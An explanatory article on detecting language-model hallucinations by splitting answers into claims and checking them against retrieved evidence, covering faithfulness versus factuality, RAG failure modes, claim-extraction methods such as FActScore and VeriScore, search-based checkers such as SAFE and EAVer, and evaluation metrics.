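# Detecting language-model hallucinations by checking claims against retrieved evidence

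## What it means to check a claim against evidence

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or piece of a word. This procedure does not ensure that the text is true, and models often produce fluent, confident statements that are false or that no source supports. Researchers call both kinds of statement hallucinations, and they do not always make clear which kind they are testing for.

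To find hallucinations in a language model's answer, a detector can split the answer into claims, which are single statements that can be true or false. It then finds passages relevant to each claim, called the evidence, and gives the claim a verdict based on whether the evidence supports it.

In an invented example, a doctor asks an AI assistant about a new drug for preventing strokes and gets this reply: "The trial enrolled 412 patients and the drug cut strokes by 30%, so guidelines recommend it for everyone over 65." According to the trial report, 412 patients took part, and strokes occurred in 10% of those without the drug and 7% of those who took it. Under a separate guideline, the drug "may be considered" over 65 in patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder that makes strokes more likely. The reply's enrolment figure is right. The 30% is right as a relative reduction,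 since 3 is 30% of 10, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that 30 in every 100 patients avoided a stroke. The claim about guidelines is overstated, because the guideline's wording is much weaker and applies only to patients with atrial fibrillation.

### Faithfulness and factuality

A claim is faithful if it agrees with a particular document, whether or not the document is right, and factual if it agrees with the world. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) made this distinction in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a study of one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. Annotators read 500 articles, each with four machine-written summaries and one by a journalist, and marked all text that the article did not support. More than 70% of the summaries contained unsupported text. Most of it was new information rather than a distortion of the article, and over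 90% of these additions were also false. The systems are long obsolete, so the rates are out of date, but true additions are still a problem. One summary correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, though the article never mentions the year.

Maynez and colleagues thought it was not an error for a summary to add information missing from its source, provided the addition is true and makes the summary better, and they noted that the field had no consensus on this. Their view seems reasonable for a news digest. It is harder to accept for a doctor reading a summary of a trial report, who may want to know that a figure came from the report and not from the model's training.

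An answer can be factual without being faithful to its source, and vice versa. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, imagine a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a model given this document answers "Paris", the answer is factual but unfaithful; "Mars" would be faithful but false. Bang and colleagues would reserve the word hallucination for conflicts with the model's input or its training data, and treat plain falsehood as a separate problem. On their definition, a model whose training ended in 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, when it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Games. A detector can hardly apply this definition, because few people outside the developer can search a model's training data, and Bang and colleagues themselves use Wikipedia as a stand-in. Most detectors instead test whether a claim agrees with certain documents, which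 establishes factuality only as far as those documents are correct and complete.

### Why answers built on documents still contain unsupported statements

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the usual way to give a model documents to work from. The system searches with the user's question, adds the best-matching passages to the model's input, and has the model write an answer from them. This helps a great deal, but the model can still make claims that are not in the passages.

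Sometimes the search is at fault. *SoK* (2026), a survey of RAG systems that search in several rounds, attributes remaining hallucinations to passages that are on topic but lack the needed fact, documents that conflict, and models that miss material in the middle of a long input. In other cases, the model answers from what it learned in training. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested this by asking three commercial RAG products 18 questions, three times each. The document collection did not contain the answers, so the products should have declined. OpenAI's product answered anyway in 22.2% of trials and Google's in 98.1%. Of the 53 answers from Google's product, 33 were factually correct, and a test of accuracy alone would have counted them as successes. CustomGPT.ai, where the three researchers work, had the lowest rate at 16.7%, but 18 questions are too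 few to rank the products. The more useful finding, which does not depend on the ranking, is that an answer can be correct without being grounded in the documents.

A false premise in the question can also cause a model to give a false answer. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how the GDPR, the European data protection law, requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many systems answered as if it did.

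Das and colleagues also measured how often such errors occur in eight RAG systems answering 317 legal questions, some about the GDPR and some about a civil code in French. They counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or failed to support it. The best system paired OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, with an ordinary keyword search. On the GDPR questions, 1.5% of its claims were hallucinated, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one such claim because an average answer made about 18 claims. Half of the affected answers contained only one hallucinated claim. The worst system, which used a small open model, had at least one hallucinated claim in 48.3% of its GDPR answers.

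These rates vary considerably with the questions. On the civil code, the GPT-5 system had a hallucinated claim in 8.3% of answers to the benchmark's questions and in 33.8% of answers to another 71 written by a legal expert. Das and colleagues leave expert review of the claim labels to future work, so the figures include any labelling errors. Still, the pattern of one bad claim among many sound ones is the main reason to check individual claims rather than whole answers. If an 18-claim answer were simply labelled "hallucinated", the reader would still have to find the bad claim.

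### Which documents to check against

A detector can check an answer against the passages in the model's input or against passages it finds through its own search. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) uses one test of each kind. In RAGTruth, human annotators compared answers with the supplied context and marked spans that conflicted with it or went beyond it, whether or not those spans were true. In LongWiki, a language model splits a long answer into claims, and a second step judges each claim against passages retrieved from Wikipedia.

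Checking against the original passages needs no new search and measures faithfulness. It cannot catch a mistake that was already in the source. If the trial report misprinted the enrolment figure, a claim that repeated the misprint would pass. A fresh search comes closer to measuring factuality, and can catch such a mistake if another document has the right number. But it can also miss the page that proves a true claim, which makes the claim look unsupported.

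If the assistant had only the trial report in its input, the sentence about guidelines would have no support, because the report does not discuss guidelines. A fresh search might find the guideline itself, which would give the detector grounds to call the sentence an overstatement. The difference is sharper in the Olympics example, where "Paris" fails against its document but passes against Wikipedia. A verdict therefore means little without knowing which documents the detector used.

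Other methods use no documents and look for signs of hallucination in the model itself, such as low probabilities for the words it generates or disagreement between several of its answers to the same question. Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 such measures on three small open models and found that they were often only weakly linked to hallucination, especially when the test was whether answers were faithful to supplied passages.

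### Three relations and a binary label

Evidence can support a claim, contradict it, or do neither. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these cases with a news item in which Apple's shares reach a record after strong international sales, briefly valuing the company at $900 billion. The article supports a claim that repeats this. It contradicts a claim that the shares fell sharply and took the valuation below $600 billion. It neither supports nor contradicts a claim that demand for the iPhone X in emerging markets drove the record. That claim may well be true, but a reader could not tell from the article.

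Bergeron and colleagues call the contradiction an "intrinsic" hallucination and the iPhone claim an "extrinsic" one. Bang and colleagues use "extrinsic" differently, for a conflict with the training data.

Most detectors then merge contradicted claims with those that are not in the evidence. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, offer a practical test for the merged label: a claim is faithful if an ordinary reader would agree that, according to the document, it is true. Everything else is hallucinated. The classifier, the component that judges one claim at a time, estimates

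P(y | document, claim),

where y is 1 if the document supports the claim and 0 if it does not. In terms of the three relations,

P(y = 0 | document, claim) = P(contradicted | document, claim) + P(not in the evidence | document, claim).

Combining contradicted claims and claims missing from the evidence under one label is convenient, since an application that only has to decide whether to show a claim may not need the reason it failed. But the single label discards information a user could act on, because a contradicted claim needs correcting, while a claim missing from the evidence may only need a better search. This is one reason to give an explanation along with the verdict.

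Even the binary label depends on how strictly one reads "supports". Bergeron and colleagues require the document to contain the information explicitly. The trial report contains 10% and 7% but not 30%, so the claim fails on a literal reading. Under Si and colleagues' test, a reader who can do the subtraction and division would probably accept the claim.

### Where the framing comes from

The three relations come from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) describe an early large collection of NLI examples in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed workers the caption of a photograph and asked for three new captions, one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running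 through a field", their examples were that there are animals outdoors (entailment), that some puppies are running to catch a stick (neutral) and that the pets are sitting on a couch (contradiction). They collected 570,152 pairs. When other workers relabelled a sample, agreement was lowest for neutral pairs, at 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.77 for contradictions. In one experiment, Bowman and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction into "non-entailment", as hallucination detectors do.

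In NLI, systems receive the text to compare a claim with. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) required them to find it. Annotators wrote 185,445 claims from Wikipedia sentences, deliberately altering many of them, and other annotators labelled each claim Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. A system had to find the right pages, pick out the relevant sentences and then choose a label, which is roughly what a detector with its own search does today. The 2018 baseline chose the right label for 50.91% of claims, but for only 31.87% when it also had to return the correct evidence, so nearly two in five of its correct labels came without the required evidence. In some of those cases, the system may have found valid evidence that the annotators had missed, since the regular annotators recorded only about 72% of the evidence that expert annotators found without a time limit.

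FEVER also shows that it can be hard to tell whether evidence refutes a claim or is insufficient to judge it. Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, but Thorne and colleagues told annotators to label "Shakira is Canadian" NotEnoughInfo, because a person can hold two citizenships. The guideline in the stroke example raises the same difficulty. "May be considered" for patients with atrial fibrillation clearly does not support a recommendation for everyone over 65, but whether it contradicts one depends on whether leaving out the other patients counts as excluding them from the recommendation. This distinction doesn't affect the binary label, because the claim is hallucinated either way.

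### Counting a detector's errors

Researchers evaluate a detector by comparing its verdicts with trusted labels, usually from people. Suppose a detector judges 200 claims, of which 40 are hallucinated.

| | Detector flags the claim | Detector passes the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated claim | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Sound claim | 16 | 144 | 160 |

Recall is the share of hallucinated claims that the detector flags, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are hallucinated, here 30 of 46, or about 65%. Both figures treat "hallucinated" as the positive class. Some papers use "supported" instead, so their precision and recall are calculated from different cells of the table.

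Plain accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is 174 of 200, or 87%. This is less impressive than it looks, because a detector that passed every claim would score 80%. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the share of hallucinated claims caught (75%) and the share of sound claims passed (144 of 160, or 90%), which gives 82.5%. The detector that passes every claim scores 50% by this measure.

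The F1 score combines precision and recall for one label: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). F1 is about 70% for "hallucinated". For "sound", precision is 144 of 154 and recall is 144 of 160, so F1 is about 92%. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, about 81%, so the rarer label counts as much as the common one.

Bergeron and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which doesn't show users how a detector's errors are split between missed hallucinations and false alarms. A detector that caught only 26 of the 40 hallucinated claims and never flagged a sound one would also score 82.5%. The doctor would see no false alarms from it, but it would miss four more false or unsupported claims.

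## Splitting an answer into checkable claims

Before a detector can check claims, it has to extract them from the text. Most detectors use a language model for this. The model picks out the sentences that state something checkable, splits them into claims, and rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. Researchers call this rewriting decontextualization. Some systems do it before splitting, some after, and some in the same step.

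The reply about the stroke drug is a single sentence: "The trial enrolled 412 patients and the drug cut strokes by 30%, so guidelines recommend it for everyone over 65." All of it is checkable. If the assistant had added that this was wonderful news, the model should have left that out, because no document could show it to be true or false. Splitting at "and" and "so" gives three claims, which still need decontextualizing, since "the trial" could be any trial and "it" could be anything. If the doctor's question named the drug as X, the finished list would be:

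- The trial of drug X enrolled 412 patients.
- Drug X cut strokes by 30% in the trial.
- Guidelines recommend drug X for everyone over 65.

The list leaves out the "so" in the reply, which implied that guidelines recommend the drug because of the trial. If a guideline recommended the drug for everyone over 65 but came out before the trial, all three claims would pass even though the reply gave a false reason for the recommendation. To catch this error, the list needs a fourth claim, that the recommendation is based on the trial's results. This claim is harder to check than the others because the evidence has to connect the guideline with the trial.

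*HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) checks claims that need reasoning separately. GPT-4o sorts claims into "extractive" ones, which a passage can support or refute directly, and "inferential" ones, which need further steps. The 30% would probably count as inferential, because it takes a calculation. Small classifiers check the extractive claims, while GPT-4o gathers supporting facts for the inferential ones and reasons through them. Average balanced accuracy on five datasets was 74.6%, and it fell to 67.2% when the classifiers checked every claim. Some of that drop may be because the classifiers are weaker models than GPT-4o. Sorting can't help if splitting the text has already removed an inference, so Oomen and colleagues split summaries into whole clauses rather than the smallest possible facts.

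### FActScore: counting supported facts

The practice of scoring long answers by their smallest facts goes back to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They wanted to measure how factual language models were, and found whole sentences too coarse a unit. An average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. They instead broke each answer into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and computed

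f(y) = (atomic facts in y that the source supports) / (all atomic facts in y),

where y is the answer. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts that it answers. If the evidence supports the first two claims about the stroke drug but not the third, the reply scores 2/3, or 67%.

The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia roughly meet these assumptions, so Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. A language model proposed the atomic facts, annotators corrected them, and other annotators checked them against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, 71.5%. All three systems are long out of date, but later work still uses the method and often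 the same biographies.

Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also automated the process. Their best automatic versions came within two percentage points of the human score for each system. But a detector's users see individual verdicts, and a close average can hide errors in those. A small Llama-based checker made mistakes in both directions, which largely cancelled out in the average. ChatGPT judged individual facts better, but it often marked unsupported ones as supported, so its scores were too high.

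### VeriScore: leaving out what cannot be checked

FActScore's method extracts everything in the text. This does little harm in a biography, but many answers also contain advice, opinions, examples and jokes. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) therefore extracts only verifiable claims, each of which describes a single event or state and includes the details, such as time and place, needed to identify it. The system reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after it, plus the user's question if there is one, so it can select, split and decontextualize claims in one step.

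Three annotators compared VeriScore's claims with those of SAFE, a system that extended FActScore's approach beyond biographies. They preferred SAFE's claims in only 26 of 360 judgements. As it should, VeriScore also extracted far more verifiable claims per sentence from continuations of non-fiction books (about 2.3) than from short stories (0.03).

Some verifiable claims are hard to split. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. Confirming the victory and the reputation separately would not show whether the victory strengthened the reputation. The claims VeriScore extracted from answers to general questions averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for FActScore's claims from biographies, and Song and colleagues found that long, complex claims were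 often judged inconclusive.

### Errors in the list of claims

Splitting errors can make an answer look either worse or better than it is. Dropping a qualifier can make a true statement look false. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." An earlier system, RefChecker, splits text into triples of subject, relation and object. One triple contains only the claim that France has a population of 64.5 million, while others contain the year and the exclusion. A source that includes the overseas departments in its count would contradict the first triple, even though the answer was right.

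A claim with an unresolved pronoun may not specify what the detector should look up. For example, FActScore's method extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. A search for that sentence could return pages about anyone in the film.

A splitter may also produce a claim that the answer never made. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, gives the example of a biography that states Flaherty's birth date wrongly. If the language model replaced it with the correct date, December 18, 1949, while splitting, the claim would pass and the hallucination would go unnoticed. This is the most worrying of these errors, because the resulting claim is clear, complete and true, and only a comparison with the original answer would expose it. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*,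 tell their model to copy claims word for word to prevent such corrections. But strict copying rules out decontextualization, because the model can't replace a pronoun such as "his" with the name it refers to.

Treating an opinion as a factual claim usually causes a false alarm. For example, SAFE extracted "I am 1000% better" from one text. No search will find support for that, so most detectors would call it a hallucination. SAFE also extracted "3.2 is a number", which will always pass but is useless to the reader.

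### Small claims against lost context

Small claims show what is wrong, but they are more likely to lose a date, a condition or a reason. Longer claims keep these details, but one wrong detail makes the whole claim fail. TriQua tries to avoid both problems by attaching qualifiers to triples. It represents the French sentence as the triple (France, has population of, 64.5 million) with two qualifiers, one for the year and one for the exclusion. The classifier checks the triple and its qualifiers together and marks the part that is wrong. A triple with m qualifiers counts as m + 1 units, so if only the year is wrong, the claim gets two-thirds of the credit, whereas VeriScore would give it none.

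Liu and colleagues tested the scores on 157 of the FActScore biographies. With the largest Qwen3.5 model they used, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for RefChecker and 9.0 for VeriScore. TriQua's lead depended on partial credit, because its error rose to 9.2 points when each triple and its qualifiers counted as a single claim. However, the human scores were counts of atomic facts, which favours any method that counts small units. Partial credit makes sense for comparing models, but a doctor still needs a warning about a claim that is only two-thirds right.

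Liu and colleagues also had language models judge the claims extracted from longer answers on subjects such as business and virology. According to one judge, the original text supported 98.5% of TriQua's claims, 97.0% of VeriScore's and 92.9% of RefChecker's. VeriScore scored higher than TriQua on whether claims could stand alone, at 98.0% against 95.4%. When the researchers looked at VeriScore's output themselves, they found that it sometimes added context that was not in the text, so decontextualization can itself introduce errors.

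DecMetrics offers three ways to measure the quality of a split, all using NLI classifiers:

- Completeness is the estimated probability that the claims, taken together, support the original text.
- Correctness is the share of claims that the original text supports.
- Semantic entropy measures how little the claims overlap. The method groups claims where one supports another and computes −Σ P(C) log P(C), where P(C) is the share of claims in group C.

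The three claims about the stroke drug form three groups, so their entropy is log 3, or about 1.1. If the model returned the sentence unsplit, completeness and correctness would be high but entropy would be 0. Completeness should in principle also reveal the missing "so", since the three claims together don't show that the guideline relied on the trial. But the classifier may miss this, because Huang trained it on examples in which whole claims were missing. None of the measures directly tests whether a claim can stand alone.

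Huang also used the sum of the three measures as a reward for training small splitting models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce outputs that earn a higher reward. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) added a reward for correct verdicts. Its model, DAD, first decides whether a sentence contains anything verifiable. It then rewrites the sentence to make sense out of context, lists relationships such as cause and comparison, and writes the claims. Listing the relationships is meant to preserve words like "so". DAD was trained first on examples written by a much larger model, then with rewards for correct formatting, for claims that led a fixed classifier to the right verdict, and for meeting a checklist that included keeping necessary qualifiers and adding nothing new.

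| Splitting method | Average claims per input | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 22.92 | 64.3% |
| VeriScore's prompt | 8.33 | 69.6% |
| DyDecomp | 1.66 | 64.7% |
| DAD | 8.14 | 71.4% |

The table shows averages over six tests. DyDecomp, from *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), is a system trained to decide whether to split a text further. It hardly split the texts at all in these tests. The methods that produced the fewest and the most claims both did worse than those that produced about eight, though the methods also differ in other ways.

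Training helped DAD mainly on biographies, the kind of text it had trained on. Balanced accuracy there was 2 to 6.5 points higher than with the same model and prompt without the training. On FELM, a set of ChatGPT answers to questions about world knowledge, it rose only from 56.3% to 56.4%. When Magomere and colleagues removed the checklist and the worked examples and rewarded only format and correct verdicts, the model learned to split less, and its F1 on FELM fell from 68.6% to 64.9%. A splitter can apparently learn to suit one classifier on one kind of text while getting worse on others.

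### How the number of claims changes the score

The same answer can get different scores depending on how it is split into claims. If a splitter added "There was a trial of drug X" and "The trial had patients" to the list of three claims, the stroke reply's score would rise from 67% to 80%. SAFE did something similar with a sentence about Longwood House, Napoleon's residence on St Helena, producing separate claims that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best, and that it is one of the best in the world. A single mistake in identifying the house would count as four errors, while a correct identification could be credited several times.

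The number of claims in a sentence is partly a matter of judgement, even when the claims are sensible. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators split 277 sentences and disagreed on the number of claims in 66 of them. ChatGPT produced more claims in 48 cases and fewer in 18. Scores are therefore hard to compare unless the same splitter produced the claims behind them.

FActScore also rewards caution, since an answer with one safe fact scores 100%. VeriScore discourages this by adding a target number of claims, K. If an answer has N claims and S of them are supported, then

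precision P = S / N, recall R = min(S / K, 1), and F1@K = 2PR / (P + R).

For each kind of task, Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims across all the tested models' answers. The stroke reply, with S = 2 and N = 3, scores 80% if K is 2 but 44% if K is 6. In their experiment, one version of GPT-3.5 averaged about 16 sentences per answer and scored 56.0, while a later version averaged under 9 and scored 43.5. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to length, but are unsure whether longer answers should always score higher.

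A detector that only flags individual claims doesn't need such a score. But each unnecessary claim still requires its own search and classification, and the reader may get several warnings about the same mistake.

### Whether splitting is necessary

The main argument for splitting is that support for most of a claim can hide an error in the rest. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a three-part claim about the degeneration of certain brain cells. The sources contradicted one part, but strong support for the other two could mislead a classifier that read the whole claim at once. The classifier reached the right verdict when it judged each part separately.

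On benchmarks, this advantage mostly disappears. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting each claim into its two to four atomic facts barely changed GPT-4's results and had mixed effects on smaller classifiers, at two to four times the cost. Si and colleagues repeated the test with ten detectors, using GPT-4.1 to rewrite the claims. Splitting changed macro-F1 from 76.1 to 76.6 for GPT-4o, from 86.1 to 85.9 for GPT-5.2, and from 86.4 to 86.6 for their own model, FaithLens. No detector gained more than half a point. Decontextualization alone improved none of them and lowered one detector's score by 0.3. These differences are too small to justify the extra work on text of this kind.

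Splitting can also make checking less accurate. On a benchmark that supplies the evidence for each claim, Liu and colleagues found that one Qwen3.5 model scored 87.6% F1 when it judged claims whole and 83.5% with TriQua, which rejected some sound claims because it was strict about each small part. *Think Right, Not More* (2025), a study of claims about numbers, found that breaking claims into yes-or-no questions lowered performance because some questions concerned side issues and misled the model.

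In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) suggest that the benefit of splitting depends on the evidence given with each part. They split rumours posted on Twitter during news events, and annotators chose the relevant passages for each part. With these passages and the correct verdict on each part, a model judging the whole rumours improved from 56.4% to 62.7% macro-F1. When a model predicted the verdicts instead, the score was 59.6%. On another dataset, where the model received no verdicts on the parts and saw the same evidence after each one, splitting reduced macro-F1 from 75.5% to 68.8%. Much of the gain therefore depends on finding the right passages for each part, which an ordinary detector must do without annotators.

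Most of these benchmarks probably understate how much splitting helps with long answers. Their items are already short claims, often a single sentence, so little is left to split. They usually supply the evidence too, so they don't measure any benefit from searching separately for each claim. And they score only the verdict on the whole item, so a detector gets no credit for showing which part is wrong.

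There is less evidence from long answers, and it is not very encouraging. Magomere and colleagues included a set of long Microsoft Copilot answers in their tests. DyDecomp produced fewer than two claims per answer and caught only 8% of the answers that contained unsupported material. DAD produced about 31 claims per answer and caught 50%, but wrongly flagged 39% of the sound answers. Its balanced accuracy was 55.5%, slightly above the 50% expected from random guessing.

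## Finding the evidence

Once a detector has a list of claims, it needs evidence to check them against. Checking the claims about the stroke drug requires two documents, the trial report and the guideline. A detector can take this evidence from the passages in the assistant's input, a curated collection, a knowledge graph or the open web.

### Sources of evidence

The passages in the assistant's input are enough for testing faithfulness, but a test of factuality usually needs one of the other three sources.

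A curated collection holds documents that someone has chosen for their quality. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. From memory alone, standard models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 macro-F1. With summaries of PolitiFact's articles, GPT-4o reached 0.90. Web search alone raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's models did worse with search than without it. All these models are now old. The collection also fit the questions unusually well because it included PolitiFact's own article on each test claim, with the verdict. The models mainly had to find the right summary and copy its rating.

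CHECK, a system for checking medical answers, uses a database built from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of clinical trials. In *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025) used a Llama model to summarise the register's long, technical records, including those of about 68,000 trials with reported results. To check an answer, a language model decides separately whether the database supports it and whether the database contradicts it. An answer that the database only supports counts as a fact, and one that it only contradicts counts as a hallucination. If the database does neither, CHECK reports a coverage gap, and if it does both, a judgement error. The researchers asked the answering model 15 questions about each of 100 trials, giving it three different amounts of information.

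| Information given to the model | Fact | Hallucination | Coverage gap | Judgement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial title only | 38% | 31% | 29% | 2% |
| Full record from the register | 78% | 3.6% | 16% | 2.4% |
| Curated summary | 97% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.7% |

Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues report that CHECK cut hallucinations from 31% to 0.3%. However, the first figure is for a model that saw only a title and the second is for one that saw a full summary, so the drop mostly reflects the value of good documents rather than detection. The same Llama model also wrote the summaries, answered the questions and judged the answers against the summaries. Human reviewers examined a sample of the summaries and judgements, but an error in an unreviewed summary could have carried through to the answers and judgements.

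A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Barack Obama, birthplace, Hawaii). Its evidence is short and easy to read, but it leaves out many facts. *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval* (Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) compared DBpedia, a graph drawn from Wikipedia, with web search on 1,000 FEVER claims. The graph alone had a precision of 0.944 and a recall of 0.734, while web search alone had a precision of 0.912 and a recall of 0.908. Using the graph first, and the web only when the graph was not enough, gave a precision of 0.920 and a recall of 0.916. That is barely better than the web alone, but in one version of the system only about 23% of claims needed a web search.

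The open web covers the most subjects and is the most up to date, but it is also the only one of these sources likely to mix accurate and inaccurate evidence, such as the guideline and a news story that misreports it.

### From a claim to a few passages

The simplest search query is the claim itself. Many systems have a language model write several queries instead, in case a relevant page uses different words. For example, Kolli and colleagues' system turns a claim into three to five queries and collects up to 100 snippets, the short extracts on a search engine's results page. A small model then scores each snippet's relevance to the claim, and the system keeps the best five.

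Older ranking methods compare words. In TF-IDF, the weight of a word in a document is commonly

(number of times the word appears in the document) × log(N / n),

where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Rare words therefore count for more than common ones, and the documents whose weighted words best match the claim come first. Newer methods turn the claim and each passage into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, so that a passage can match without sharing any words with the claim.

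Neither matching words nor comparing meanings is always the better way to find evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compares TF-IDF, which matches words, with AIC CTU, a system that compares meanings and won a 2025 fact-checking competition. It measures the share of relevant documents that each method places among its top results. On SciFact, a set of biomedical claims, TF-IDF found 22% in its top five and AIC CTU found 73%. On AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with evidence from the web, TF-IDF did better but found only 13%, compared with 7% for AIC CTU.

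How many passages to keep depends on how good the ranking is. TF-IDF's share on SciFact rose from 22% with five documents to 81% with 20, but AIC CTU's rose only from 73% to 75%. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, keeping three, six or nine summaries made little difference, because the right one was among the first three 96% of the time. Keeping more passages also gives the classifier more irrelevant text, which can cause errors.

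### SAFE and its successors

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, established the use of web search to check long answers. According to *PASS-FC* (2025), a language model splits the answer into self-contained facts, drops those irrelevant to the question, and checks each of the rest through a series of Google searches. The model can use the results of one search to write the next query. It then reasons over all the results and labels the fact supported or unsupported.

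SAFE makes a fixed number of searches for every fact, however simple. With five searches per fact, the results often repeat each other, according to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025). In one case, repetitive and misleading snippets caused SAFE to produce the false conclusion that the film *City of God* had received 50 Academy Award nominations.

*FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) lets the model decide after each step whether to search again or give a verdict, so a model that is confident from the start does not search at all. FIRE was slightly more accurate than earlier systems and reduced search costs by a factor of 16.5 on average. Xie and colleagues also found that models kept writing nearly identical queries, even when told to look for something new. Stopping the search after two very similar queries in a row reduced the search cost for 631 claims from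 $0.44 to $0.29 with no loss of accuracy.

More recent systems share evidence between claims. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to group claims about the same person or event, search for evidence only when a group contains a claim it is uncertain about, and write short, reusable notes on the results. The paper compares this model with earlier systems, including VeriFastScore, which uses whole sentences as search queries and judges all the claims together.

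| System | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 69.3 | 48.1% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36.3% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 74.1 | 35.9% |

The search counts are averages over two datasets, and the other figures come from FaStFact-Bench, the one that human annotators labelled. Zheng and colleagues scored a verdict only if the system's claim closely matched the wording of one on the annotators' list. Each system was therefore tested on a somewhat different set of claims, so the accuracy figures are only roughly comparable. The reduction in searches is clearer, but even EAVer accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims.

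### How retrieval spoils a verdict

The most common problem is probably that the search misses the right passage. When Usmanova and colleagues gave two Llama models evidence chosen by annotators instead of evidence found by TF-IDF, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. Some misses were simple. In one, the search failed to match a claim that a drug "inhibits" tumour growth with an abstract that used "suppresses". In another, it returned a paper on sea-surface temperature for a joking social-media post about melting ice caps. Other claims needed two passages, and the search found only one.

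Poor evidence can be worse than none. Usmanova and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on small samples of AVeriTeC and of ClimateCheck, a set of climate claims from social media. They kept the instructions the same and compared three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Found by TF-IDF | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Chosen by annotators | 87.3% | 70.9% |

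The drop to 38.1% may exaggerate the harm. If the passages were irrelevant, "not enough evidence" was a sensible answer, but it still counted as an error. The model may also have seen some of these public claims, and articles checking them, in its training data. Letting it ask for a second search raised accuracy to 47.6% on AVeriTeC but lowered it to 56.4% on ClimateCheck, so searching again does not reliably help.

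A passage about a similar but different result can be more misleading than an irrelevant one. One system checked the correct claim that a vaccine candidate cut symptomatic COVID-19 by 90%. Its search returned a report on a different arm of the trial, where the figure was 70%, so the system labeled the claim refuted. The same could happen to the 30% figure in the stroke example if the search found a trial of a different dose.

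Evidence also goes out of date. *CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) collected fresh evidence for several benchmarks and examined the claims where three models all disagreed with the official label. It attributed 57 of these disagreements among AVeriTeC's 500 test claims, and 245 among 5,000 claims in another set, to old or incomplete evidence in the benchmarks.

But newer evidence can also mislead a detector. One of their examples is the claim that the US Surgeon General had previously said masks would not protect the public from the coronavirus. The benchmark labelled it true, but all three models labelled it false after reading a 2021 article about how the advice had changed. This looks like a mistake, because the claim was about the Surgeon General's earlier advice. A detector therefore needs the date a claim refers to as well as the date its evidence appeared.

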